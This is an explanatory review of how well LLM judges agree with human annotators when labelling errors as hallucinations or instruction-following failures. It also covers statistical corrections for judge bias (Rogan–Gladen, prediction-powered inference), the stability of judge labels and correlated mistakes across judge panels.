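A person and a judge can agree that an answer is bad but assign the error to different categories. In the annual report example, a person might label five bullets with an invented figure a hallucination, while the judge labels them an instruction-following failure. A test of whether the judge spots bad answers would count this as agreement, even though the two would report different rates for each type of error. Few studies compare judges with people on these two labels, but several test similar pairs, such as misreading a supplied text and making something up about it.

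### Misreading or invention in legal reasoning

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, gave five models 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure. Each question came with a passage explaining the relevant law. The models reasoned step by step, and each faulty step could have three kinds of error:

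- Misinterpretation: the model misreads or leaves out part of the passage, question or options, or applies a rule wrongly.
- Factual hallucination: the step contradicts the facts of the scenario or makes something up.
- Irrelevant premise: the step doesn't help to answer the question, even if it is true.

Misinterpretation is broader than instruction-following failure, but the two overlap when a model misreads the question.

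Four students labelled the steps in 120 chains of reasoning, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each chain. Four of the models had written the chains in response to the same 30 questions. When Mishra and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assign the same labels, it often chose different ones. It labelled many misinterpretations as hallucinations or irrelevant premises, and it labelled some hallucinations and irrelevant premises as misinterpretations. Mishra and colleagues don't publish counts of these errors.

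They attribute the swaps to overlap between the categories. A grader can check a factual hallucination directly against the passage, but may need the expert's answer to recognise a misinterpretation, which is a wrong inference. But a hallucinated fact can also cause a wrong inference, in which case one step contains both errors.

In one question, Marla moves from Montana to Colorado for a two-year hairdressing course. According to the passage, people are domiciled where they live without definite plans to leave. A model wrote that Marla's intent to stay for the length of the course could make Colorado her domicile. GPT-4o flagged this step when prompted to look for misinterpretations, because a stay with an end date isn't indefinite. It flagged the same step for much the same reason when prompted separately to look for hallucinations. Either label is defensible, because the step misapplies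 the rule and also attributes to Marla a plan she didn't have, since she meant to leave the course if she disliked it.

Human annotators face similar choices. In another question, a company sues a man called Pollux, and a model describes the case as a dispute between two companies. The annotator called this a factual hallucination, but misinterpretation would also fit, because its definition includes misunderstanding the legal situation.

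### A better judge and an uninformative test

Mishra and colleagues then split the judge's work into several calls to GPT-4o:

1. One call checks each step for any error, without naming it.
2. Two more calls look only for misinterpretations and only for irrelevant premises.
3. To find hallucinations, one call writes questions about the step and another answers them from the passage. A contradiction between the answers and the step counts as a hallucination.
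4. A final call combines the findings and can keep more than one label.

The new judge and people checked the same 120 chains, and a match counted only if both the category and the explanation agreed. The judge matched people on 115 of 132 faulty steps (87%) and accepted 361 of the 405 steps that people had found free of error (89%).

This result is weak evidence of a solution because the test could hardly detect the original problem. Of the 131 error labels that people assigned, 115 were misinterpretations and only 8 were factual hallucinations. A judge that found every error and always called it a misinterpretation would have chosen the right category about 88% of the time.

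The results on all 175 questions give another reason for doubt. The table compares them with the human labels for the 30 shared questions.

| Model that wrote the steps | Faulty steps, people | Faulty steps, judge | Misinterpretations among errors, people | Misinterpretations among errors, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 44% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 65% | 91% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 50% | 97% | 66% |
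| GPT-4 Turbo | 19% | 37% | 93% | 65% |

For three of the models, the judge put about a third of the errors into the two categories that people hardly used. It also found far more errors than people did. The full set of questions was probably no harder than the sample, because all four models answered a slightly larger share of it correctly. The judge may therefore have been stricter on the full set than the comparison on 120 chains suggests. Mishra and colleagues don't explain the difference.

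Some of the extra errors may be false alarms. One published example includes the statement that Marla's intent is somewhat ambiguous. The judge marks it as a misinterpretation, although Mishra and colleagues themselves describe her plans as ambiguous.

### Finding an error and naming it

Three studies report both how often a judge and a person agree that something went wrong and how often they name the same error. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) examines hallucinations in industrial tasks that several agents carry out together. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) covers hallucinations in code, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) looks at agents that answer questions from stored memories.

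| Study | Agreement that something went wrong | Agreement on the kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Answers* | 79% of 224 runs | 77% of the 141 runs that both flagged |
| *Refusing the Impossible* | 94% of 138 responses | 67% of the 42 responses that both called hallucinations |
| *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* | 92% of 200 answers | 85% of 200 wrong answers |

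The percentages for *Beyond Final Answers* follow from its published recall, precision, kappa and error counts. The judge missed hallucinations in 12 runs and wrongly flagged 36 correct runs. In another 32 runs, the judge and the person both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or location. The paper concludes that detecting a hallucination is easier than classifying it.

The paper's figures support this for only some types of hallucination. Agreement (kappa) was 0.46 on whether a run contained any hallucination. It was 0.60 or more for scope, procedural and factual hallucinations, which a grader can recognise from nearby evidence, and 0.21 or less for logical and referential hallucinations, which require comparing several steps. The judge was therefore better at naming some types than at deciding whether a run was free of hallucination, and it flagged about half of the runs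 that people had found correct.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, a single judge also did well on one set of labels and badly on another. It agreed with the human on 28 of 42 hallucinated responses when labelling how the model behaved, and on 29 of 30 when labelling how the hallucination appeared. The paper therefore describes its results for behaviour as indicative rather than exact.

The 94% in the table may be slightly too high. The researchers labelled the 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, but then re-examined every disagreement and corrected their labels. The human labels were therefore not fully independent of the judge, as in the study by Jin and colleagues.

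The memory study classified each wrong answer as a retrieval failure (the system didn't fetch the right memory), a utilization failure (the agent didn't properly use what it fetched) or a hallucination. Most disagreements between the judge and people were over whether an error was a retrieval or a utilization failure. People found only seven hallucinations among the 200 wrong answers, and the judge gave six of them the same label. That 86% agreement is encouraging, but one more disagreement would have lowered it to 71%.

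*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) gave models responses already known to contain a hallucination and asked only whether each conflicted with the user's input, the earlier conversation or facts about the world. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average F1 of 0.70, weighted by how common each category was. The weakest scored 0.17, and the rest were between 0.40 and 0.60. Most models did better on conflicts with facts than on the other two categories. Conflict with the input is the category closest to instruction-following failure, so the results suggest that judges recognise false statements more reliably than departures from what the user supplied.

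### One impression for every criterion

An evaluator can ask the judge about each category separately, as the FACTS benchmarks do, so that the judge doesn't have to choose between them. This works only if the judge answers each question independently.

In *REPA*, Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) asked people and judges to compare pairs of responses to 1,003 Russian queries. Three native speakers compared each pair separately on ten error types, including failure to follow the request, factual errors, repetition and unjustified refusal. For each type, they decided whether the first response was better, the second was better, both were good or both were bad.

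The researchers then tested eight judges on 20 queries per error type, using only queries on which all three people had agreed. The table gives the best judge's macro-F1 in each case, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Error type | Best judge, no example in the prompt | Best judge, one example |
|---|---|---|
| Request following | 47.9 | 49.2 |
| Factuality | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| Relevance | 45.3 | 49.0 |
| Repetition | 41.0 | 34.6 |
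| Refusal | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Contradiction | 5.5 | 8.5 |

These results are poor for cases that people found clear. The scores for refusal and contradiction are lower than random guessing should give, which is around 10 if people always chose the same label and around 25 if they used all four equally. This is probably because people usually saw no fault in either response, while the judges named a winner anyway. Pugachev and colleagues suspect that their prompts described the error types in too little detail.

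Judges also changed their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. On request following, the most consistent judge, T-Pro, did so in 27% of cases, and the least consistent, GigaChat Lite, in 52%.

Because each label compares two responses, the data can't show whether a judge mistook one error for another in a single answer. The rankings do suggest that the judge didn't keep the criteria separate. For each error type, Pugachev and colleagues used the Elo system from chess to rank the six models that wrote the responses. Llama 2 13B Chat came first on three of the ten types by the human labels, but on nine by the labels of GigaChat Max, the judge they considered best. GigaChat Max seems to have carried a general preference for that model into its labels for repetition, fluency and refusal.

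*How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) describes a 2024 test in which Hu and colleagues altered texts in ways that affected only one quality criterion. The judges often confused the criteria despite explicit instructions.

An evaluator could run the same kind of test on instruction-following failures and hallucinations, starting with an accurate summary in the three bullets the prompt requested. If the evaluator changes one revenue figure, only the verdict on hallucination should change. If the evaluator instead keeps the figure and splits one bullet into two, only the verdict on instruction following should change. The evaluator knows which error each version contains, so this test needs no human labels, although made-up errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

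### Does the explanation match the verdict?

Mishra and colleagues asked their judge to assign labels and explain them. The explanations help a person check the labels, but a stated reason may not be what produced the label.

Terentowicz and colleagues tested whether a model's overall score depends on the errors it lists. Three open-weight models read summaries and stories, listed the errors in each, explained them, rated their severity and then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then edited the list of errors and had the model produce the score again. If the score depended on the listed errors, it should have changed when they did.

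Editing the errors often didn't change the judges' scores as expected. One edit added an error described as covering the whole text and completely ruining its quality. The score stayed the same for 56% to 81% of the stories and 29% to 76% of the summaries, depending on the judge and the dataset. Another edit lowered the severity of every error by two points. Of the summaries that Nemotron, one of the three judges, had scored 4 for factual consistency, 74% still didn't reach 5.

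These experiments concern scores, and nobody seems to have run the same test on error categories. Until someone does, a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the judge labeled an error "hallucination" for the stated reason.

### Letting the judge write its own categories

Some disagreements come from forcing errors into a fixed list. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge no such list. For each output that has failed an automatic check, the judge describes the most important problem in a sentence or two. It then takes these descriptions one at a time and either adds each to an existing category or creates a new one. The final report lists the types of error and their counts.

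The researchers wrote their own descriptions of the main problem in 297 failed outputs from 12 datasets. They used another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to check whether the judge's description named the same problem. GPT-4o matched the human description in 66% of cases, and the best judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, did so in 69%. The results varied widely by task.

| Task | GPT-4o named the same problem as the person |
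|---|---|
| Turning pizza orders into structured data | 94% |
| School mathematics | 88% |
| Rewriting toxic sentences | 78% |
| Translation from English to Russian | 66% |
| Following general instructions | 56% |
| Answering questions from a writing forum | 31% |
| Answering questions from a lifestyle forum | 19% |

Chirkova and colleagues describe three typical disagreements. In some cases the judge's reasoning was faulty. For example, a model wrote a name in English when the stored answer was in Russian, so a program searching the output for the stored answer didn't find it. GPT-4o, the judge, attributed the failure to extra information in the output, which can't make such a search fail.

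In other cases, the judge, GPT-4o, oversimplified. When a question had two valid interpretations, it reported only that the response lacked the expected term. This matters for error rates because the model that wrote the response had neither ignored an instruction nor invented anything.

The third kind of disagreement is about how far back to trace the cause of a problem. In one case, a person wrote that the output had reached its length limit, and the judge wrote that the answer was incomplete. Both were right, but the comparison counted their descriptions as different. A judge with a fixed list of categories could call the incomplete answer an instruction-following failure, while a person might put the length limit under "other errors".

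The reports can look more alike than the labels they are based on. For the task of rewriting toxic sentences, the table shows the human's categories beside the closest ones from GPT-4o.

| Person's category | Outputs | Judge's category | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence still toxic | 7 | Inadequate toxicity mitigation | 12 |
| Written in English instead of Russian | 6 | Language preservation failure | 6 |
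| Meaning changed | 5 | Contextual meaning alteration | 5 |
| Extra comment | 4 | Extraneous commentary inclusion | 4 |
| Refusal to answer | 6 | Inconsistent task refusal | 2 |
| Part of the sentence left out | 3 | Tone modification through omission | 1 |
| Reply instead of a rewrite | 2 | Non-toxicity commentary deviation | 1 |

Three of the counts are identical, but the judge found only two of the six refusals. Some of the other four may be among its extra cases of inadequate mitigation, since a refusal leaves the sentence toxic. Equal counts don't show that the person and the judge put the same outputs into a category.

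To check this, Chirkova and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings put the same pairs of items together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. GPT-4o's groups scored 0.36 against the person's on this task but only 0.14 on average over all the datasets. On artificial data, where the same few problems were reworded many times, they scored 0.73. So the grouping method works reasonably well when the descriptions are clear, and much of the trouble with real outputs probably comes from unclear descriptions and genuine disagreement about where categories begin and end.

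The judge's reports can still be useful. In one test, a model answered questions about dates, and only 4% of its answers passed the automatic check. The judge classified 29 answers as correct but marked wrong, for example because the model had written the option's letter and the date when the stored answer was only the letter. After the researchers changed the prompt to ask for the letter alone and explain the date format, the pass rate rose to 30%. A second round of changes raised it to 62%.

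Chirkova and colleagues also found, in preliminary tests, that a judge allowed to list several problems per output tended to make some up. GPT-4o usually listed three, whatever the output. It also invented problems in correct outputs when the researchers didn't filter those outputs out first. If a judge with a fixed list of labels behaves the same way, letting it give every label that applies would inflate both error rates. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each error might help, because the judge would no longer be producing a list.

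### Judges that disagree with each other

A label can also depend on which model is the judge. Mishra and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash and kept the same prompts. On the steps written by Mistral 7B, Gemini detected 78% of the errors, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. But it labelled only 21% of the correct steps as correct, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, so it would have reported errors in most of the reasoning it judged.

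More recent judges also differ. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to grade answers to 371 questions about satellite and aerial images. Each judge decided whether the reasoning or answer contained anything the image didn't support. If so, it labelled the hallucination as factual (a wrong object, attribute or position), logical (such as an invalid inference or a contradiction), or both.

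To measure agreement on the first decision, Liu and colleagues compared each judge with the other two wherever those two agreed.

| Judge | Agreement with the other two | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.9% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-Max | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.8% | 0.57 |

They call this a conservative estimate, but it leaves out every case on which the other two judges disagree, and those are likely to be the hardest. The method also favours judges that resemble each other. When Gemini 3 Pro disagrees with the other two, the case counts against it but drops out of the comparison for them. Its low kappa shows that it differs most from the other judges, which doesn't by itself mean that it is wrong. However, a check against human labels on a small sample gave the same ranking.

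Liu and colleagues combine the three judges by majority vote to decide whether an answer contains a hallucination. To assign categories, they keep every label from any judge that flagged the answer. Suppose all three judges flag the same 100 answers and label 20, 30 and 50 of them as logical hallucinations. The combined count would be at least 50, and it would be 100 if no two judges gave that label to the same answer. The reported rate of a category therefore rises as the judges disagree more about it. A majority vote on each category would avoid this, but it would miss errors that only one judge detected.

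### Do people agree with each other?

A judge can't match a human standard that varies from person to person. For the legal questions, three annotators separately labelled ten chains of reasoning, and kappa for each pair was between 0.78 and 0.86. That is high, but the ten chains all came from one model and contain only about 45 reasoning steps. The annotators also had an eleven-step written guide, which told them to check the expert's answer and to give each reasoning step every label that applied.

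People agree less without a fixed list of categories. Two of Chirkova and colleagues' annotators each described the main problem in the same 100 outputs, and their descriptions matched only 57% of the time. GPT-4o matched a single person 66% of the time, though on a different set of outputs. Some of the disagreement between the annotators came from wording. For example, one wrote that the response was incomplete and the other that it had stopped too early, and Claude counted these as different problems. In a separate check on 50 outputs, strong models including Claude agreed with a person's judgment 85% to 90% of the time.

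Both human figures would probably be lower for answers with two unrelated faults. Chirkova and colleagues told their annotators to skip outputs with more than one problem because the correct description would be ambiguous. An evaluator needs a precedence rule for these outputs.

In *REPA*, at least two of the three annotators agreed on 89% of the comparisons for factuality, but three people choosing at random among four labels would produce such a majority 62.5% of the time. The test of the judges used only queries with unanimous labels, so it doesn't show how judges handle pairs on which people disagreed.

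When a judge and a person disagree, then, the judge isn't always at fault. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a way to find out what is. An evaluator first counts how often each human label meets each label from the judge:

M_ab = Σ_i 1{y_i = a, ŷ_i = b}

Here y_i is the human label for item i, ŷ_i is the judge's label, and M_ab is the number of items that the person put in category a and the judge put in category b. In the memory study, for example, the judge called one hallucination a utilization failure, so M is 1 for that pair of categories. The evaluator looks for categories that the judge uses too often or too rarely, and for pairs that the judge confuses in both directions, as GPT-4o did with misinterpretation and factual hallucination.

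For each large group of disagreements, the evaluator then reads five cases, or up to ten if the cause is unclear, and assigns the group to one of four sources:

- The judge made a mistake, because the written definition clearly supports the human label.
- The human label is wrong, because the definition clearly supports the judge, or people labelled similar cases differently.
- The wording of the definition is faulty, and the evaluator can repair it without changing what the category means.
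- The definition doesn't settle the case, and settling it would take a new criterion.

Five to ten cases are enough to notice a faulty definition but not to measure how often each source is to blame.

In the example of the five bullets with an invented figure, both labels fit if the prompt defines both errors but has no precedence rule, and choosing between them requires a criterion the prompt doesn't give. Counting a disagreement between the judge and a person as the judge's mistake would then be unfair, and a stronger judge wouldn't remove it. Under Continual-NExT's rule, the written instructions support "instruction unfollowing", so a person who labeled the output a hallucination would be the one to correct.

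## From judge labels to error rates

Once people have labelled a sample of failures, an evaluator can use their labels to correct the judge's totals for the rest. This gives an estimate of how many failures were hallucinations but doesn't identify which ones.

### Correcting a two-way split

Suppose that every failure is either an instruction-following failure or a hallucination. On the failures people checked, the judge labelled 80% of the instruction failures correctly but also called 30% of the hallucinations instruction failures. On a new set, it labels 50% of the failures as instruction failures. If p is the true share, then

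0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5

p = (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4

Of every 100 failures, 60 are hallucinations and 40 are instruction-following failures, but the judge labels 50 as each. It mislabels 18 hallucinations as instruction-following failures and 8 instruction-following failures as hallucinations, so its errors only partly cancel.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and show that the direction of the bias depends on the true share of failures. With the error rates above, the judge overstates the share of instruction failures when the true share is below 60% and understates it when the true share is higher.

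Measured differences between models shrink too. If retraining cuts the true share from 40% to 20%, the judge's figure falls only from 50% to 40%. The models stay in the right order as long as the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. In the trivia test by Thakur and colleagues, Mistral 7B was a mediocre judge of single answers (Scott's pi of 0.66) but ranked nine models almost exactly as people did. Gemma 2B distorted the ranking by scoring some models too high and others too low.

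The correction also increases chance variation. With 400 failures, the judge's 50% figure has a standard error of 2.5 points. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the standard error to 5 points, so a 95% interval around the corrected 40% runs from about 30% to 50%.

### How many failures to check by hand

That interval treats the 80% and 30% as exact, but they come from a sample as well. Call these two rates a and b, and let r be the share the judge reports for n failures. If people checked m₁ instruction failures and m₂ hallucinations, the squared standard error is approximately

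[r(1 − r)/n + p² × a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b)/m₂] / (a − b)²

If people check 200 failures drawn at random, about 80 will be instruction failures and 120 hallucinations. The standard error is then 7.9 points, and the interval runs from about 24% to 56%.

This is worse than ignoring the judge, since the 200 human labels alone estimate the share with a standard error of 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming the judge can label unlimited outputs. A judge that is equally accurate on both categories has to be right at least 85% of the time, and more often if the true split is uneven. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

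Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's share on the unchecked failures and adds the human share minus the judge's share on the checked ones. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the untuned version has lower variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table applies the paper's formulas to 200 checked failures and 400 that only the judge has labelled, with a true share of 40%.

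| Method | Standard error, judge in the example | Standard error, judge right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 3.2 | 2.4 |

With the weaker judge, 400 extra labels reduce the error by at most 0.3 points, so an evaluator would do better to improve the prompt or check more failures by hand.

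### Reusing the checked sample on another model

Checking failures by hand takes a lot of work, so evaluators may want to reuse one checked sample for every model. Whether this works depends on how the models differ.

If only the mix of failures changes, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, but prediction-powered inference doesn't. In the retraining example, where the true share falls to 20% and the judge's labels give 40%, the correction gives (0.4 − 0.3)/0.5 = 20%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 10-point gap from the old sample and gives 30%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

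The correction fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose the new model's inventions are more blatant, so that the judge mistakes only 10% of them for instruction failures, while the true share of instruction failures stays at 40%. The judge now reports 38%, a false drop of 12 points, and correcting with the old rates gives 16%, a false drop of 24 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two judges marked responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

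| Subject | True lead | Raw labels | Correction, same error rates for both models | Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but the correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the divisor, 0.5 in the example above, was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. When the error rates were measured separately for each model, the interval included zero but was very wide, from −64 to +53 points.

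Fiedler recommends reporting each model's divisor with an interval, and drawing a weaker conclusion if the divisors are small or differ. This can miss problems, as it did in mathematics, where the divisors were moderate and not significantly different but the correction still produced a false lead for Qwen.

These judges marked answers as right or wrong, but the same arithmetic applies to judges that separate instruction failures from hallucinations. Continual-NExT attributes 45% of LoRA's forgetting and 37% of MAGE's to instruction failures, when other errors are excluded. If the judge had the error rates from the example for both methods, the true shares would be about 30% and 14%. But if it mistook 19% of MAGE's hallucinations for instruction failures, instead of 30%, the true share would be about 30% for both methods, and the reported difference would come entirely from the judge's errors.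 Telling these cases apart requires human labels for each method.

The FACTS Grounding figures allow a rough test of whether judges' error rates transfer. Three judges found 8.6%, 15.1% and 18.0% of the same model's responses ungrounded. Correcting each figure with that judge's published error rates gives about 9% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, 9% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% with GPT-4o. The first two corrected figures agree, and chance could explain why GPT-4o's differs, since its standard error is nearly 5 points.

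### Three categories

With three categories, the evaluator needs the full confusion matrix, a table that counts the items for each pair of human and judge labels, with each row divided by its total. Here is an invented example.

| Human label | Judge: instruction | Judge: hallucination | Judge: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction failure | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Hallucination | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Other error | 20% | 20% | 60% |

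Let C_ab be the entry in row a and column b, p_a the true share of category a, and r_b the share that the judge reports for category b. Then

r_b = Σ_a p_a C_ab, or in matrix form r = Cᵀp

p = (Cᵀ)⁻¹ r

If the judge's labels are 49% instruction failures, 40.5% hallucinations and 10.5% other errors, solving for the actual rates gives 40%, 50% and 10%. Hallucinations are then the most common error, although the raw labels rank instruction failures first.

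The calculation becomes unreliable when two rows are similar. If the judge labelled other errors in nearly the same proportions as hallucinations, replacing one with the other would hardly change its totals, so one couldn't tell from them how many there were of each. In the two-way case, rates of 80% and 75% would mean dividing by 0.05, which turns a standard error of 2.5 percentage points into one of 50. When two rows are identical, or one is a weighted average of the others, the matrix has no inverse, so there is no unique solution.

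Rare categories are a more common problem. Less than 1% of LoRA's forgetting in Continual-NExT is in the "other" category, so a random check of 400 failures might include three or four such errors, too few to estimate a row. *When F1 Is Not Enough* warns that judges can also assign catch-all labels like this one too often or too rarely when the prompt doesn't say exactly when they apply. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories before applying the correction.

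Even with enough data, the correction reduces bias but adds noise. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with six categories and 200 checked items, 250 of 1,000 items belonged to one middle category. The judge's count for that category was 312 and the corrected count was 265, but the correction raised the standard error from 2.4 items to 11.8.

A correction can also give an impossible result. If the judge in the two-way example reported 25% instruction failures, the formula would give −10%. A small negative share can arise by chance, but a large one means the judge's error rates don't apply to the new failures.

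The correction does not remove the effect of a precedence rule. It estimates what people would have reported under the same rule, so it still leaves out hallucinations that the rule hides. With multi-label grading, the evaluator can correct the instruction-following failure rate and the hallucination rate separately.

### Asking the same judge again

Running the judge twice is much cheaper than paying people to label a sample. But it measures only whether the judge repeats itself.

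*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this on instruction following. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements, then judged every text 90 times. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about each instruction and gave a reason. All the judges ran at temperature zero, which minimises randomness.

On average, the verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. For small judges, agreement fell as low as 88.6% on some rules with several parts, which could matter for error definitions that combine several conditions.

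The reasons varied far more. Shergadwala grouped equivalent reasons and measured the share of runs in the largest group.

| Instruction | Runs that gave the most common reason |
|---|---|
| No more than 200 words | 19% |
| An action-oriented vision | 35% |
| A punchy slogan as the headline | 83% |
| At least two project examples | 96% |

A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. The measure treats any two different counts as different reasons, even 155 and 156, so 19% overstates the problem for a text well under the limit. But near the limit, a miscount could change the verdict.

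Shergadwala did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, so the 99% does not measure accuracy. A judge that mislabeled the same 30% of hallucinations as instruction failures in every run would be perfectly stable, and averaging its runs would not reduce the bias. The practical advice to check anything countable with code is sound.

### Irrelevant images

A judge that labels identical inputs consistently can also change its labels when irrelevant parts of the input change. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen judges on 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket". The judges chose among four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal. They saw each sentence in three conditions: without an image, with an image that matched its meaning, and with an image of the opposite meaning. The prompt told them to ignore the image.

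Adding a matching image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. As a control, the researchers kept the image and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6%. Adding an image changed more of each judge's labels than deleting the instruction did.

The image's content didn't move the labels in the expected direction. When a judge's label differed between the two images, only 37% of the changes were towards the meaning the image showed. Agreement with the human majority barely changed, at 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. The overall score didn't reflect the changes in individual labels because the judges gained about as many correct labels as they lost.

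A reported split between instruction failures and hallucinations could hide judge errors that cancel out in the totals. An evaluator who wanted only the totals might not mind, but anyone using the labels to choose which outputs to fix or retrain on would get a different set than correct labels would give.

One of the thirteen, Qwen3-VL-32B, changed about 18% of its labels with either image. It belongs to the same family as the Continual-NExT judge, but the Continual-NExT labels may not be equally unstable, because the task is different and the images in the Continual-NExT prompts are the material to be judged. The result still suggests that changes in layout or surrounding material are worth testing before comparing rates from two versions of a prompt.

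### Can the judge replace a human labeller?

Omar and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, on their judges. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed this test in 2025. It leaves out one human labeller at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining labellers at least as well as the omitted one does. The evaluator sets a margin by which the judge may fall short in this comparison.

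The results depended on which people the judges had to match. Two groups of three people labelled 100 sentences each, and one group had experience with the task and knew the study's design. No judge passed against that group with any of the four prompts. Two judges passed against the other group with the prescribed slack of 0.15, and seven passed with a slack of 0.20.

Omar and colleagues attribute the tougher standard to closer agreement within the experienced group (Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, against 0.57), but the difference in kappa could be due to chance. Still, it is awkward that a judge passes the test more easily when the people it might replace are inconsistent.

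The seven judges that passed at least once weren't stable either. An image changed about 15% of their labels, compared with 9% for the change of prompt. Omar and colleagues conclude that a pass applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and presentation.

The alt-test also doesn't measure the direction of a judge's mistakes. A judge might agree with people often enough to pass even if most of its errors mislabel hallucinations as instruction-following failures, so the evaluator would still need the confusion matrix to estimate error rates.

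### Panels that share mistakes

Adding judges can reduce errors, but not if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each mistake 30% of hallucinations for instruction-following failures. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would mislabel 21.6% of hallucinations, and all three judges would be wrong on 2.7%. If they all made the same mistakes, both figures would be 30%.

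*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Zhou and Lin made false statements by changing a number or a name in true ones. They then asked three small open-weight models whether each statement was factual, without giving them any reference text. The correlation measures the extent to which the judges missed the same false statements.

| Altered detail | Correlation between misses | All three accepted it | Expected if independent | Ratio |
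|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.402 | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.13 |
| Name | 0.368 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 18.13 |

The panel unanimously accepted far more of the altered numbers, so the larger ratio doesn't mean the greater danger. Some misses are probably shared because the statements are hard for any model. To limit this effect, the last three columns include only statements that GPT-4o had recognised as false.

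Evaluators often send an output to a person when the judges disagree, but this misses any mistake that all the judges make. A unanimity rule, like the eligibility rule in FACTS Grounding, also protects less against wrong verdicts than one would expect from the number of judges.

Giving the judges evidence helped more than taking a vote among them. When the same three judges could read a trusted reference, they never unanimously accepted an altered number or name that GPT-4o had caught. But references made them worse at spotting statements that contradicted themselves, and the majority accepted 13.8% of these, up from 1.3% without references. When a weak search tool replaced the trusted references, checking every accepted scientific claim reduced the share of false claims accepted from 21.1% to 1.6%, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 59.5% to 29.5%.

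Larger models from different companies share mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to checking a claim against a document. The standard was the majority of 100 human labels. For k judges whose mistakes have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

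k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the figure to 1.93, apparently because the best judges failed on the same hard cases.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points, but identifying that member requires human labels. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Some of these cases may have no clear right answer, but the judges' mistakes were also strongly correlated on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

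The shared mistakes were biased toward "contradiction". Wrongly choosing that label accounted for 51% of the confusions on items that all nine judges got wrong, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of the sentences. A majority vote preserves this kind of bias, so a panel's totals need the same correction as a single judge's, using a confusion matrix measured on the panel's final labels.
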